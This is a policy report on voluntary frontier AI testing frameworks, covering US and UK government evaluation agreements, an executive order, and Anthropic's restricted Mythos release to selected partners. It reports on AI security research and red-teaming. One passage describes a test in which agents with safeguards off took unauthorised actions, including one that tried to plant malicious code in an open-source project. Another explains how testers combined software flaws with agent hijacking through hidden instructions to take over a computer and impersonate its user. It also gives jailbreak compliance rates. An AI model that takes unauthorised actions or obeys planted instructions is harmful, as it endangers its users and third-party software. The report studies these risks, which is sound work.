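# Voluntary frontier AI frameworks: who takes part, how trusted partners are chosen, and what governs government access to proprietary models

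## What a voluntary framework has to decide

Under a voluntary frontier AI framework, the developer of a very capable AI model lets a government examine it before the public can use it, although no law requires this. The United States and Britain both rely on such frameworks. In the American one, officials also have a say in which outside organisations get the model early.

The models that count as "frontier" change over time, and sources define the term differently. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, uses it for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also includes models up to a year behind the leaders. The narrower definition suits review before release, which aims to examine abilities that no earlier model had.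 A model consists of its weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. Many leading developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets customers send text to the model and receive text back. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights. Pre-deployment testing examines a model's capabilities and safeguards before general release, when the model becomes available to any ordinary customer.

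The current American framework grew out of a worry about software security. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and gave it to about 50 partners instead of the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by 22 May the company had reported some 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Many remained unpatched partly because the customary 90 days for a fix had not yet run out, but some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down. The danger is easy to overstate, since the security firm VulnCheck found that AI-discovered flaws were no more likely than others to be exploited in the first half of 2026, as CyberScoop reported in July. But this is weak evidence about the effects of a general release, because only selected users had the strongest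 model for most of that period.

Officials who hear of such a model want to see it before criminals or foreign intelligence services do, but no federal statute entitles them to. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills before Congress as of 4 December 2026, none of which had become law. Officials therefore ask developers for access. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump issued in June 2026, created a procedure for this, under which a developer may give the government a model for up to 30 days before other early users get it.

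### Why each side might agree

The first gain for the government is warning. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US standards agency NIST that tests commercial models, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The second gain is defensive use. If a model can find security flaws in a hospital's network, officials would like the hospital to have it before an attacker does, and the order directs the Homeland Security Secretary to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such tools. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, says its purposes are to understand the risks and help developers strengthen their security.

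The developer gets expertise that it cannot hire. Much of what makes an answer about nuclear weapons dangerous is classified, so a private company has trouble recognising which answers to block. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, on a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that Anthropic was already using the filter on Claude's traffic. Government testers also help by finding weaknesses in safeguards. One attack they devised led Anthropic to rebuild the architecture of its safeguards instead of patching the single hole, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). That is a developer's account of its own partnership, though a company has little reason to invent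 a story in which outsiders defeat its defences.

Developers may also take part to earn goodwill, which matters most to companies that sell to the state. TechTarget doubted whether the American review would be voluntary in practice for vendors bidding for federal contracts. A developer may also hope that early talks will spare it a late surprise, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department applied to two Anthropic models ten days after the order, ending public access to them. But taking part offers little protection, because section 5 of the White House order leaves every existing legal power of the agencies intact. A developer that agrees to give access gains no immunity from those powers.

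### The four design questions

Once both sides are willing, they have to settle who takes part, who chooses the early users, what protects the developer's model and data, and what the public can check.

A framework can define its participants by what their models can do or by company revenue. Under the order, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified threshold for cyber capability. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria are public. A classified threshold keeps adversaries from learning which capabilities worry the government, but a developer cannot work out alone whether its model exceeds the threshold and has to ask. Revenue is much easier to check. A draft federal bill would cover only developers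 with gross revenue above $50 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. That would spare start-ups but miss a small laboratory that builds a dangerous model.

Officials can also invite the companies they know. This is the quickest way to begin, but it favours companies that already have contacts in government. Stan (2026) makes this complaint in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reporting that the preview of the federal framework largely left out open-source developers. Open-weight models are difficult to handle under any rule because nobody can recall weights after publication. A review after that point can do little more than warn people.

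Trusted partners are the organisations that may use a model before its general release. A developer that picks them alone can move in days and knows its product best, but it has commercial reasons to favour its customers. Officials can put a water utility ahead of a bank with a large software budget, but they can also grant early access as a political favour. Another law firm, Fenwick, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, calls the criteria a "still-undefined competitive consideration". The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives a new model to one party's national committee before an election, but not to the other's. No public rule would forbid this or bring it to light.

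The order has developers and government choose partners together, but as of October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identified no established criteria for choosing them. Publishing criteria would address much of the objection, but they would take time to write, and some applicants would learn to describe themselves in ways that fit them.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest list of protections. Developers can use nondisclosure agreements, accounts that expire, access limited to what each tester needs, records of who opened which file, and document rooms on their own premises. All of these measures take staff time, some slow the testing, and they still leave gaps. A tester who works with several companies can carry know-how from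 one to the next without copying anything. A rival can also train its own model on ordinary outputs, a practice called distillation. A bipartisan bill of July 2026, announced by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, would let companies share more information about distillation attacks.

A government has to decide separately whether to publish its rules and whether to publish its findings. Brundage and colleagues argue that openness alone cannot create well-founded trust in frontier developers, because many details are legitimately confidential and outsiders need experts to interpret the rest. This is persuasive about findings, since a report on an unrepaired weakness helps attackers. It is much less persuasive about rules, since a list of the qualifications for a trusted partner would hardly help an attacker. The White House finalised its framework in August and had released none of it when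 CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

Secrecy reduces the confidence a framework is supposed to create. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic withheld the details of its results and just said "trust us". He was criticizing a private scheme, but the objection also applies to a public one. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the NSA Director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake.

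### Levels of access, from documents to weights

How much protection a model needs depends on how much of it the tester can access. Charnock and colleagues call access black-box when the tester can only query the model and read its outputs, grey-box when the tester can also access some of its internals, and white-box when the tester can access all of them.

Before any of these, a developer can hand over documents such as its internal test results, a summary of the training data, a list of safeguards, or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) calls this outside-the-box access. Testers can use the documents to decide where to look and to check whether the company's claims are consistent with each other, but not to verify that the claims are true. The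 developer risks revealing its methods for preparing data to competitors and its defences to attackers.

With plain API access, the tester sees what a customer would see. Each answer is evidence about the actual system, which is one reason *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have. The developer risks little beyond distillation and early disclosure of its product. But when a model declines to answer, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or the safeguards have blocked it. Sampling can also miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts on average, a tester who makes a thousand independent attempts still has a 37% chance of never seeing one (0.999 to the power of 1,000).

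Removing the safeguards deals with the first limit. The developer switches off the filters or supplies a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests, so the tester can measure what capabilities an attacker would have after getting past the defences. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Such a version will help with a cyberattack if a tester asks, and it can also cause harm by accident. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in one UK AISI exercise, with internet access on and the developer's cyber safeguards off, researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, but a human rejected it, and investigators found no real-world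 harm.

A framework also has to decide whether testers can see the model's visible reasoning and the logs around it. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and reading these steps helps testers tell whether a model is unable to do a task, refusing to do it, or deliberately performing poorly. Logs may include the scores that safety filters assign to each message, and log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word. With log-probabilities, testers can estimate rare behaviour from far fewer samples. Sharing these logs can also start to expose the developer's design. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture, and an attacker can use filter scores to see how close each attempt came to succeeding.

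Fine-tuning means training the model further on data the tester chooses. It can bring out abilities that prompting had not revealed, so it gives a more reliable upper bound on what the model can do. It matters most when customers will be able to fine-tune or download the model. If the tester's data and methods leak, however, others could use them to undo the model's safeguards.

Full access to the weights lets testers watch the model's internal activity, change it, and look for behaviour that questions alone would never trigger. But a thief who copies the weights has the product, and the developer can no longer see or stop what the thief does with it. Testers can do white-box testing without a copy by running their tools on the developer's servers or at its offices. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning and log-probabilities "clearly within reach" for developers today. They are more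 cautious about white-box access because, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had piloted it on a closed model. The evidence for its value comes from open models, and the case that developers can grant it safely rests largely on practice in other industries.

Deep access to a model is of little use if testers don't have enough time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, whereas external testers of two Claude models in 2025 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues find that in under three weeks, testers can usually run the tests they already have but cannot design new ones. The American order gives the government access for up to 30 calendar days. The full period contains about 21 working days and would just meet the European figure, but a shorter period could fall below it.

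### What happens when someone refuses

People use "voluntary", "agreement" and "approval" loosely in this field. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if one side refuses.

A voluntary commitment has no legal force. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Ticong points out that the institute therefore lost the chance for its findings to change the safeguards before launch. No penalty for Anthropic was reported.

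A company is just as free to refuse a contract, until it signs. After that, the other party can end the arrangement or sue over a breach, depending on the terms. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI look like contracts, but NIST announced them without saying what happens if a company withdraws. Contracts also protect the developer. The executive order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company that wants a binding promise of confidentiality has to get it from a contract or some other law.

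Under a licensing system, a developer that refuses review cannot legally release its model. According to Hashim and colleagues, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create such a system by requiring approval before release. Under a statutory duty, the developer needs no permission to release, but it faces penalties if it does not do what the statute requires. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose such duties on frontier developers. The draft SAFE AI Act would combine the two approaches. Government evaluators would test models inside the companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

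Under Section 3(c) of the executive order, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. Critics reply that the country has de facto licensing anyway, because the consequences of refusing a formally voluntary review are so severe that it works as a permit. The Center for American Progress bases its case on the export controls against Anthropic and on OpenAI's decision two weeks later to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The sequence suggests pressure, but it does not establish that the controls were a punishment for refusing anything. The Center itself allows that they may have been legitimate, or that another administration might have done the same.

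## The US government's testing agreements with AI developers

For almost two years before Executive Order 14409, US officials had access to unreleased models mainly through agreements between individual developers and a small NIST office that became CAISI. These agreements give the model only to government testers, not to trusted partners, so the disputes are about what the testers may do, who receives their results and whether anyone has to act on them.

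### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 agreements

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to protect unreleased weights, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, and test the models for security problems before release, partly with independent experts. The commitments gave no agency a right to see a model, and the government had no office for testing one.

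The government set up the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2024 the institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, it would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, work with the company on ways to measure and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements. For government testing, these agreements replaced the looser promises of 2023. In November 2024 UK AISI announced that it and the US institute had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

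The Trump administration revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but kept the institute, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established as CAISI that June. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy. MeriTalk identifies the earlier partners as Anthropic and OpenAI. The original 2024 memoranda therefore no longer govern the testing, and nobody has published the changes.

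By October 2026 the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

### What the agreements cover, and what they are in law

NIST has announced the agreements but has not published their texts. According to the announcements, CAISI may test models before and after release and do research with the developers. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing may take place in classified settings. NIST says it drafted the agreements flexibly to keep up with fast changes in AI. That is sensible, since a two-year-old test can be useless, but it makes it impossible to tell from the announcement how far the government's access might grow.

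The announcements leave out most of the terms a company's lawyer would look for first. NIST does not say which models a developer has to offer, how early it has to offer them, how long the government may keep a model's outputs, or who owns the test data.

The agreements' legal status is also uncertain. NIST called the 2024 documents memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as "non-legally binding agreements". Such a memorandum records what both sides intend to do, and normally neither can sue if the other changes its mind. NIST calls the 2026 documents only "agreements", so they may be contracts or memoranda under a new name.

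CAISI uses a different type of agreement with organisations that help it build tests. It has cooperative research and development agreements, which are contracts for joint research, with the data company Scale AI and the non-profit OpenMined. The Scale agreement covers test design, so little can be learned from it about the terms on which Google or xAI provides an unreleased model.

In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the section of its website about the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The published summary of the agreements survives because NIST also sent the announcement out as an e-mail bulletin. But a government that wants companies and the public to rely on an arrangement should say whether it is still in effect.

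### How a test runs

CAISI has not published a standard procedure. NIST's announcements and the developers' own accounts give the outline, with gaps at some important points.

The developer first offers CAISI a model. Lutnick has made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing, so a company should not have to negotiate separately with each interested agency. CAISI and the developer then agree on what kind of access the testers will have. Developers often remove or weaken the model's safeguards before testing. NIST does not say whether the testers usually work through an API, on the developer's premises or with a copy of the weights.

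Classified testing makes that choice harder because testers cannot type secret questions about weapons into an ordinary commercial service. The developer has to either install its model on government machines or run it on servers cleared for secret material. The first option gives the government a copy of the weights, so the protection of those machines matters as much as any promise in the agreement.

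CAISI staff then run the tests, sometimes with members of the TRAINS Taskforce, a group CAISI convenes of national security experts from several agencies. The taskforce regularly gives feedback on the evaluations. The developer can learn about weaknesses in time to fix them, and officials learn what the model can do. Any changes to the product are voluntary. The public learns the results only if CAISI or the developer publishes them.

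The length of this process is not public, and NIST has given no figure for these agreements comparable to the 30 days in the June 2026 order.

OpenAI's September 2025 account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, gives the most detailed public example. In July 2025, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a web browser and other software for its user. The testers used this access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released product and found two security flaws. The flaws looked harmless on their own because other defences blocked them. The testers got past those defences by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and would have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent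 was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The case is good evidence that government testers can find flaws a well-funded company has missed. It also shows why early access helps even when the serious testing comes later, since the testers needed to understand the system before they could attack it. But these were partly ordinary software flaws, which a company can patch overnight. Reducing a dangerous capability in the model itself may take weeks of retraining, and a developer that learns of one shortly before launch has a much harder decision to make. Anthropic's redesign of its safeguards after government testers broke through them, described in the previous section, was a larger change than OpenAI's patch.

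### The published results

Most of CAISI's published evaluations of named models cover Chinese open-weight models, which CAISI can download without anyone's agreement. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

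That gap is too large to explain by chance, but its practical importance is less clear. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing, so even a DeepSeek model that refused every request would give little protection against a determined criminal. The result matters more to a business that runs the model unmodified. CAISI chose both the tests and the American models, and it belongs to a department whose job includes promoting American industry. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a good reason for others to repeat the work.

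CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 using nine public benchmarks in cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning, along with its own test, PortBench, in which a model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language. Public benchmarks let outsiders check the work, but models may have seen the questions in training. CAISI has also worked with Britain on Kimi K3, a Chinese model. UK AISI reported that the model was behind the leading American closed models in cyber capability.

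CAISI's partnership with Scale AI keeps its test questions private to keep models from being trained on them. The partnership produced DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject, experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67% correctly.

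More worryingly, Scale found no relationship between a question's balance of risk and benefit and how often models refused to answer it. The researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit small, and fewer in the opposite case. Models often identified a question as possibly dangerous and answered it anyway.

DualChem is a limited measure of danger. Its designers want to know a model's "uplift", meaning how much it adds to what a person could already do, but a score on chemistry questions does not measure that. Researchers would have to give some novices the model and others only ordinary sources, then compare what the two groups managed. NIST has published draft guidance on such studies and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. Scale's independence is also open to question, because Meta, which develops frontier models itself, bought 49% of the company in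 2025. FedScoop names no developer that changed a model in response to the DualChem results.

CAISI acknowledges in its draft NIST guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". A company can therefore dispute an unwelcome result in good faith, and governments should be cautious about treating favourable results as proof of safety.

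### The dispute over publication

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government implemented the new executive order (summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Within days, Republican senator Ted Budd raised the issue in a letter to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios, the two White House officials most involved in AI policy (Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*). His office said he wanted CAISI to publish its research where possible because the research helps American companies that build models and benchmarks (Senator Budd's office 2026).

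In November the Associated Press went further and reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). That is too broad, because NIST's list of publications includes later evaluations of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, and new guidance for developers. The list does not include any recent evaluation of an American company's unreleased model. The reports on Chinese models may also have become narrower. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to Lutnick in August that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in those models.

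As a result, the public learns more about companies that never signed an agreement than about those that did. Some of this secrecy protects trade secrets and hides unrepaired flaws from attackers, and a developer that feared embarrassment might stop offering its models for testing. But these reasons mostly justify delaying and editing what is published. CAISI could publish its methods, the number of models it had tested and a summary of the fixes without telling an attacker much. In a letter to Trump in May, the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) similarly proposed a public catalogue of methods and findings, with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous details, and audits by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress.

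### Capacity and influence

CAISI's main asset is its staff, which Transformer reports is widely thought to include some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. CAISI can also draw on NIST's standing as a neutral maker of standards, which members of Congress stressed when they asked for more funding in April (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). It has working relationships with five leading developers, which a new agency would need time to build. Microsoft told ITPro that outside testing helps it stay ahead of AI-driven cyberattacks (*Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*).

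CAISI does all this on a very small budget. The Associated Press puts it at $10 million a year, while Transformer puts it at about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The British institute gets eight times as much according to the Associated Press and almost six times as much according to Transformer, or between $80 million and $90 million. Transformer adds that the British institute has more than three times the staff. CAISI has to cover chemistry, cybersecurity and foreign models with its budget, so it is bound to test some things in little depth.

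Transformer also compared the reports that developers publish with their models. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by CAISI. This suggests that CAISI found less, but it may have reported weaknesses through classified channels or asked the companies not to mention them. CAISI cannot easily rebut the comparison while its findings stay secret.

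More funding would not give CAISI authority. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to it. Its staff seem to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department's export controls took the model offline, but Transformer found that their evaluations had little influence on the decision. The June order then gave the NSA the leading role in judging cyber capability.

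Defenders of the voluntary approach can point out that five developers did sign, and that willing companies may show testers more than a court order would force them to. In the ChatGPT Agent case, for example, OpenAI helped the testers understand its system before they attacked it. But this works only while the company stays willing. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to pass a CAISI-based evaluation before they can win federal contracts, which would give the government some leverage without requiring a general licence. CAISI already has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI. A company that sells nothing to the government could still ignore both measures.

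A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's present duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Legal scholar Charlie Bullock told Transformer that CAISI could then do its present work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". The law would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the office, but it would not by itself require developers to submit models or act on CAISI's findings.

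The agreements also leave many developers out. Meta and Amazon both made the 2023 commitments, but neither appears in the announcements of August 2024 or May 2026. NIST has not published criteria for joining, and a small laboratory may not know whom to ask. When Scale AI announced its partnership with the institute, it said developers of any size could take the jointly designed tests through Scale and, if they wished, share the results with safety institutes around the world. That would help a small company that wants a good test, but it would not provide the government's classified expertise. Microsoft, in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, also mentions its work on shared methods through the Frontier Model Forum, but that industry body is made up of large developers.

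Frequent leadership changes have further weakened CAISI. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026) but resigned after a few months. As of November the head of NIST was acting director.

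In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Supporters told the Associated Press that it could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. After the export-control episode, CAISI's staff might understandably want to be closer to the decisions. Critics fear that officials will soften or withhold findings that are awkward for the industry. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing, because so few results on American models are published.

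## Early access chosen by the developer: Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Unlike CAISI's agreements, Project Glasswing gave banks, software companies and later water utilities access to an unreleased model. Anthropic chose these organisations itself, two months before the executive order gave officials a role in such choices.

### The announcement and the first partners

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. In a few weeks of testing, the company had used it to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old and let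 an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. The model also wrote exploits (working attacks that use a flaw), mostly without human help.

Outside testing supports Anthropic's main claim, though the company had an obvious interest in making its model sound formidable. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports an improvement over earlier models, with the largest gains in simulated attacks that require many steps.

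Anthropic withheld Mythos because it had no safeguards that could reliably block dangerous uses while allowing helpful ones. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable model first. Meanwhile, it gave Mythos to what *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026) called a "handpicked group". Anthropic named eleven launch partners. Three were the big cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google), four were hardware makers (Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom) and two were security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The others were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, which it did not name. It said it chose these organisations for their reach, since flaws in their systems expose a very large number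 of other people.

The partners had few published duties: they were to use the model for defensive work and share what they learned with each other as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and published one after 45. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. It also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security, with $2.5 million going to two security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits' face value is up to 25 times the cash, but they cost Anthropic only the computing and introduce future customers to the product.

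Partners used the model through Anthropic's API or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic therefore kept control of the weights and could cut off a partner that misused the model.

### How the group changed

Anthropic first expanded the project on 2 June. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it said it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting access. Many worked in power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware, sectors that were poorly represented in the first group. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. It had consulted the US government, among others, before expanding.

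In August the company began to offer the results of work by Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, without offering access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background. Users receive a suggested patch or an alert but cannot type instructions to the model, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans could also have Mythos 5 scan their own code. The company added a $35 million fund for open-source security, again in credits.

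On 6 October Anthropic replaced the invited group with a system of applications. It moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program, which loosens the safeguards on its models for security professionals it has vetted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work covered | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
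| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | High-risk testing of critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

The requirements become stricter with each tier. Applicants for the upper two must attest that they use background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application together with the US government. By default, Anthropic also keeps participants' data to look for misuse, so a bank testing its defences has to trust Anthropic with a record of its weaknesses.

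These rules are a large improvement on the situation in April, because applicants can now read what evidence to send and roughly how long a decision should take. But Anthropic had already given out the most powerful version of this advantage for six months without publishing such rules.

### Who was left out

Selecting partners by reach is a sensible way to protect the most people with a limited number of places, but it almost inevitably excludes small firms. An attack on a typical June partner might affect 100 million people, and a regional clinic could be highly vulnerable without coming close to that number. Since August, such a clinic may benefit indirectly if its security supplier builds Mythos into a product. Small security firms have been able to apply for access directly since October. A testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof can apply for Red Team Access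 if it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers, and can document its services and recent work.

All eleven named launch partners were American. The June expansion brought in foreign operators, but Anthropic did not name the countries or organisations, so an electricity company abroad could not tell whether its suppliers were covered. Foreign partners' access also depends on the US government, since the June export controls showed that the Commerce Department can end access to a model whatever its developer wants.

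Open-source maintainers are in a more awkward position. They look after software that anyone may use and modify, often as volunteers, and much of what Anthropic scanned was theirs. The Linux Foundation was a launch partner, and individual maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme. But most maintainers encountered Mythos through reports of bugs it had found, which they had to fix without necessarily having access to the model.

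Maintainers can now apply for Defense Access as individuals. They can also enrol in a free scanning service, described in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, which sends them reports that no human has reviewed. The service takes established projects whose failure would harm many users, and new projects do not usually qualify. Anthropic built it for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This avoids sending more reports to overwhelmed volunteers, but it leaves out the projects with the fewest people to fix flaws.

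### The argument for letting defenders go first

A capable model makes existing software flaws much easier to find, for attackers as well as for the software's owners. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. By Anthropic's reasoning, releasing Mythos to everyone in April would have let attackers start searching for flaws at the same time as defenders, while withholding it from everyone would have left defenders without such a model until a rival released one. Giving it only to defenders lets them use the time before then to repair their software.

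The conclusion follows only if defenders fix the flaws they find. A flaw that a defender has found but not fixed is just as useful to an attacker who finds it later. After discovery, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, report it, write a patch and publish it, and then users have to install the patch. Mythos made discovery far faster than these later steps. In its May update, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos took an average of two weeks to patch, and warned that the period of rapid discovery and slow repair "presents new risks".

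The length of the head start is also uncertain, because others can find the same flaws without Mythos. The security firm VulnCheck noticed several cases where maintainers seemed to have released a patch before Anthropic reported the flaw. In one case, another company, AISLE, had found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. This overlap makes repairs more urgent, since attackers may find the flaws just as quickly, and it makes exclusive access to one model less valuable than the April announcement implied.

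AI can help write patches as well as find flaws, but this does not yet remove the bottleneck. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious, complex flaws, varying the instructions and the way the models worked. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and broke nothing else. Both models had low success rates, and often closed some routes while leaving others open. Because the six cases were chosen to be hard, the results don't show how often the models can fix ordinary bugs, and both companies have since released stronger models. Still, maintainers who accept such patches without checking them are taking a real risk.

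### What the repair figures can show

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the open-source flaws it has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as a hash, a short code computed from the full description of the flaw. Nobody can recover the description from the hash. Once the time allowed for a fix has passed, Anthropic publishes the description, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company has not changed the text. This partly answers Schneier's complaint that Anthropic just said "trust us", but outsiders have to wait for the details, and a matching hash does not show that a flaw is serious.

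In November, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity reviewed the ledger as it stood on the 2nd. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) in Infosecurity Magazine, he counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, and 193 waiting to be reported. The remaining entries were 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals. Garrity concluded that the project was overwhelming maintainers with "underwhelming findings".

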